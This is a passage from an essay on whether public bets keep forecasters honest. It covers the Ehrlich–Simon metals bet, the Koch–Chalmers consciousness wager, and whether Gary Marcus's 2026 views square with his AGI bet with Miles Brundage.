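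These audits show that publishing a dated commitment isn't enough to enforce it. Anyone could find the switches, but each trial took between one and seven hours to check, and editors were often unreceptive to the findings. A bet has an advantage because the opponent has a good reason to check. Self-graded scorecards are more like trials, and they depend on readers willing to compare old posts with new ones.

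The audits also suggest that it is reasonable to accept later changes if they are disclosed. Goldacre and colleagues added two outcomes to their own study after it began and said so in the article. The published clarifications to the Marcus–Brundage bet meet the same standard, except that they are undated.

### Paying a bet without changing one's mind

The best-known bet between a pessimist and an optimist had excellent terms and was paid promptly, but it seems to have changed very little. In 1980 the biologist Paul Ehrlich believed that population growth would soon exhaust the Earth's resources, while the economist Julian Simon believed that people would find new supplies and substitutes. The Society of Environmental Journalists' *The Bet* recounts that they chose five metals (chromium, copper, nickel, tin and tungsten) and bet on what a $1,000 bundle of them would cost ten years later.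 If the inflation-adjusted price rose, Simon would pay Ehrlich the difference, and if it fell, Ehrlich would pay Simon.

NPR (2014) reported that Simon received a check from Ehrlich for $576.07 in October 1990, with no note. So metals that had cost $1,000 in 1980 cost about $424 in 1980 dollars by then.

Ehrlich couldn't deny or reinterpret this result, because anyone can look up the price of tin. But he could still dismiss the result and replace the test. He later wrote that he and his colleagues had accepted the bet even though they considered other resources more important. In 1995 he and the climate scientist Stephen Schneider offered Simon a new ten-year bet on what *Care to Wager Again?* calls "indirect measures" of environmental conditions and human health. Simon refused, comparing their offer to betting on the condition of a running track instead of the athletes' performance.

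Ehrlich may have been right that metal prices were a poor measure of environmental damage, but he should have said so before he accepted the bet. A better excuse was that commodity prices can rise or fall for a decade for reasons that have little to do with population, so one bet on them could not have settled the argument, whoever won.

The bet may even have made the argument worse. The historian Paul Sabin told NPR that he wondered whether it had encouraged people to frame environmental debates as a contest between certain catastrophe and everything turning out fine. A wager needs two clear sides, so it doesn't suit people with intermediate views.

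A smaller bet ended in much the same way. The climate scientist James Hansen bet Hugh Ellsaesser, a global warming skeptic, $100 that a record-hot year was coming soon. Hansen won within six months. According to Meadows, Ellsaesser said that Hansen had "lucked out" and that the result didn't change his opinion. Ellsaesser may have been partly right, since a single hot year is weak evidence of a long-term trend, but he could have said so before betting.

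#### A case of wine

The neuroscientist Christof Koch went further than Ehrlich when he lost a bet to the philosopher David Chalmers. In Bremen in June 1998, Koch bet a case of fine wine that someone would discover a specific signature of consciousness in the brain within 25 years (New Scientist, 2018). They settled the bet on stage at New York University in June 2023.

Koch had some grounds to dispute the loss. Researchers at the same event presented tests of two leading theories of consciousness, and some of the data favored integrated information theory, which he supported. But the evidence had to be "clear", according to Scientific American's *A 25-Year-Old Bet about Consciousness Has Finally Been Settled*. Chalmers said it clearly was not, and Koch agreed and brought out the wine.

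Koch changed his view only in part. Quanta Magazine's *What a Contest of Consciousness Theories Really Proved* (2023) reports that he publicly accepted that the field had progressed less than he had predicted, but also called the outcome "a victory for science". He then bet Chalmers again, this time that researchers would achieve the missing clarity within another 25 years. This is the "it will happen eventually" excuse from Tetlock's study, but Koch used it after admitting that his first prediction had failed, and he staked more wine on the new one.

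Koch's biggest change of mind had little to do with the bet. In the 1990s he thought consciousness might depend on brain cells firing together 40 times a second. In the decade after making the bet, well before he lost it, he moved to integrated information theory, and by 2009 he was suggesting that even a proton might have a glimmer of consciousness.

Barnett, too, had changed his mind before he paid. Ehrlich's check shows only that he kept his word, and people had to read his later writing to learn what he believed about resources in 1990.

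### Marcus on what eight tasks would prove

Dismissal is the form of goalpost shifting that a bet is least able to block, and a critic could accuse Marcus of preparing to use it. In 2024, Marcus and Brundage agreed that success on eight of the ten tasks would be "strong evidence" for the G ("general") in AGI. In 2026, Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus responded to an essay in *Nature* that claimed AGI had already arrived. They wrote in *Rumors of AGI’s arrival have been greatly exaggerated* that task-level performance, however impressive, is "not sufficient evidence of general intelligence".

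If Brundage wins, Marcus could pay him and then cite this essay to argue that the AI still isn't general. Marcus would then have used the tasks as a test of generality when AI was far from passing and rejected such tests once it was closer.

Marcus has a good reply, that strong evidence may not be sufficient. Suppose someone thinks there is a 10% chance that a system is generally intelligent, and that a general system would be 20 times as likely as a narrow one to complete eight of the tasks. If the system completes them, he should raise his 10% to about 69%, which is a big change but still leaves plenty of room for doubt.

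He can also reply that the bet requires more than a high score on some tests. The essay is mainly about benchmarks, which companies can train their models to pass, and about "individual, often well-known tasks". The bet covers ten very different tasks, several of which involve films, novels or games that the AI hasn't seen before. It can't be won with ten completely separate systems, and the judges can give an opinion on how general the successful ones are. The essay also complains that models often do well on tests and then fail when conditions change slightly. A system that could handle almost any new video game would largely answer that complaint.

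These replies work for most of the essay, but one section is harder to reconcile with the bet. Quattrociocchi and colleagues argue that different processes can produce the same behavior, so similar behavior alone gives "no insight" into whether a system has core components of general intelligence such as judgment. Their examples include pigeons that learned to recognize which photographs had people in them, even among photographs they hadn't seen before. Nobody concludes from this that the pigeons reasoned about people in the abstract.

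All ten tasks in the bet test behavior. If behavior gives no insight into generality, then success on eight tasks can't be strong evidence of it, and adding more tasks wouldn't help. Marcus can't consistently hold both views in their strongest form.

He doesn't need the stronger one. The pigeons would have failed immediately if asked to summarize a film. In another of the essay's examples, language models and people rated the reliability of news sources. Their ratings often matched, but the models gave confident verdicts where people withheld judgment because there was little evidence. That is a difference in behavior, and the researchers found it by looking at more than the final rating. Both examples show that a narrow test can mislead, which is a good reason to use a broad one like the bet.

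#### The counter-charge

Marcus and his co-authors think other people have moved the goalposts. They argue that AGI originally, and for many years, meant flexible competence across a wide range of situations, including unfamiliar ones. More recently, they say, some people have redefined it as good performance on benchmarks or the ability to do a large share of economically useful work. They suggest commercial incentives may have encouraged this.

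The *Nature* essay counted success on the Turing test as evidence of AGI, but Marcus had rejected that test in 2014, long before language models could pass it. He has been consistent on this point, and people who now declare victory because of five-minute conversations are using an easier standard than his.

The history gives him less support on how a system must work. The essay relies on Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter's 2007 definition of intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. That definition requires a lot of breadth but doesn't restrict how the agent achieves its goals. A system that could achieve almost any goal almost anywhere would satisfy it even if its internal processes were nothing like a person's. Requiring human-like processes therefore also changes the definition, by making it stricter.

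An economic definition of AGI isn't obviously weaker. A system that met Alexander's, by being able to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs, would probably have to cope with many unfamiliar situations. One reader of the bet objected that it requires more than AGI, because prize-caliber books and discoveries verge on superintelligence.

A skeptic can be right that enthusiasts have lowered the standard for AI and still be raising it himself. Marcus should be judged on whether he keeps to what he wrote in 2024. So far he has had no occasion to break his word, because AI hasn't clearly done any of the ten tasks, let alone eight. His 2026 essay looks compatible with the bet only if it is read as an attack on benchmarks rather than on all behavioral evidence. He could remove the doubt by saying now that he would accept the judges' opinion on how general the winning systems are.

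### Why people who bet may be unusual

A critic could object that this is weak evidence about skeptics in general, because few skeptics bet. Barnett, Besiroglu and Vitor conceded when they lost, but people who expect to make excuses have good reason not to bet.

This kind of selection can have a large effect. Imagine 1,000 skeptics, of whom 200 would concede honestly if they lost and 800 would shift the goalposts. If 10% of the honest ones bet but only 1% of the others do, there will be 20 honest bettors and eight dishonest ones. Someone who looked only at the bettors would conclude that 71% of skeptics are honest, when the true figure is 20%. (The numbers are invented, and the real proportions could be much better or worse.)

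People who put forecasts about AI on record seem unusual. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, described the 421 people who answered a survey at the start of 2025. The organizers had recruited them mainly through X and an AI newsletter. Half expected that by 2030 machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and three-quarters saw more than a 10% chance that this would lead to something as bad as human extinction. Most people, and certainly most skeptics, don't hold these views.

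The group's median forecasts for several AI benchmarks were close. For example, the group expected a best score of 40% on a set of very hard mathematics problems, and the actual best was 40.7%. But it expected the combined annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to reach $16 billion, and it reached $30.4 billion. Because the forecasters were volunteers, this is weak evidence that people in general, or skeptics in particular, underestimate AI companies' revenue.

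The objection applies less to public figures like Marcus and Brooks. Readers mostly want to know whether to trust these two men, and their own records are the right evidence for that, however unusual the men are. If honest skeptics are more likely to accept bets, a reader who knows nothing else about two skeptics also has some reason to trust one who accepts over one who always refuses. This reason is weak, because people also refuse bets when they are short of money, dislike gambling or think the terms are bad.

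A serious objection to the claim that betting makes people honest is that people who bet may already be more willing to concede. Bullock and colleagues avoided this problem by randomly choosing whom to pay, but they studied people answering survey questions about politics, not commentators with a reputation to protect.

Nobody seems to have run a similar experiment with AI skeptics, though it wouldn't be very difficult. Researchers could recruit a few hundred people who doubt that AI will soon manage some task and ask a random half of them to write down what they would conclude if it did. Once AI had managed the task, the researchers could ask everyone how much that mattered, and see whether those who had written down an answer were less likely to say the task had never been a good test.
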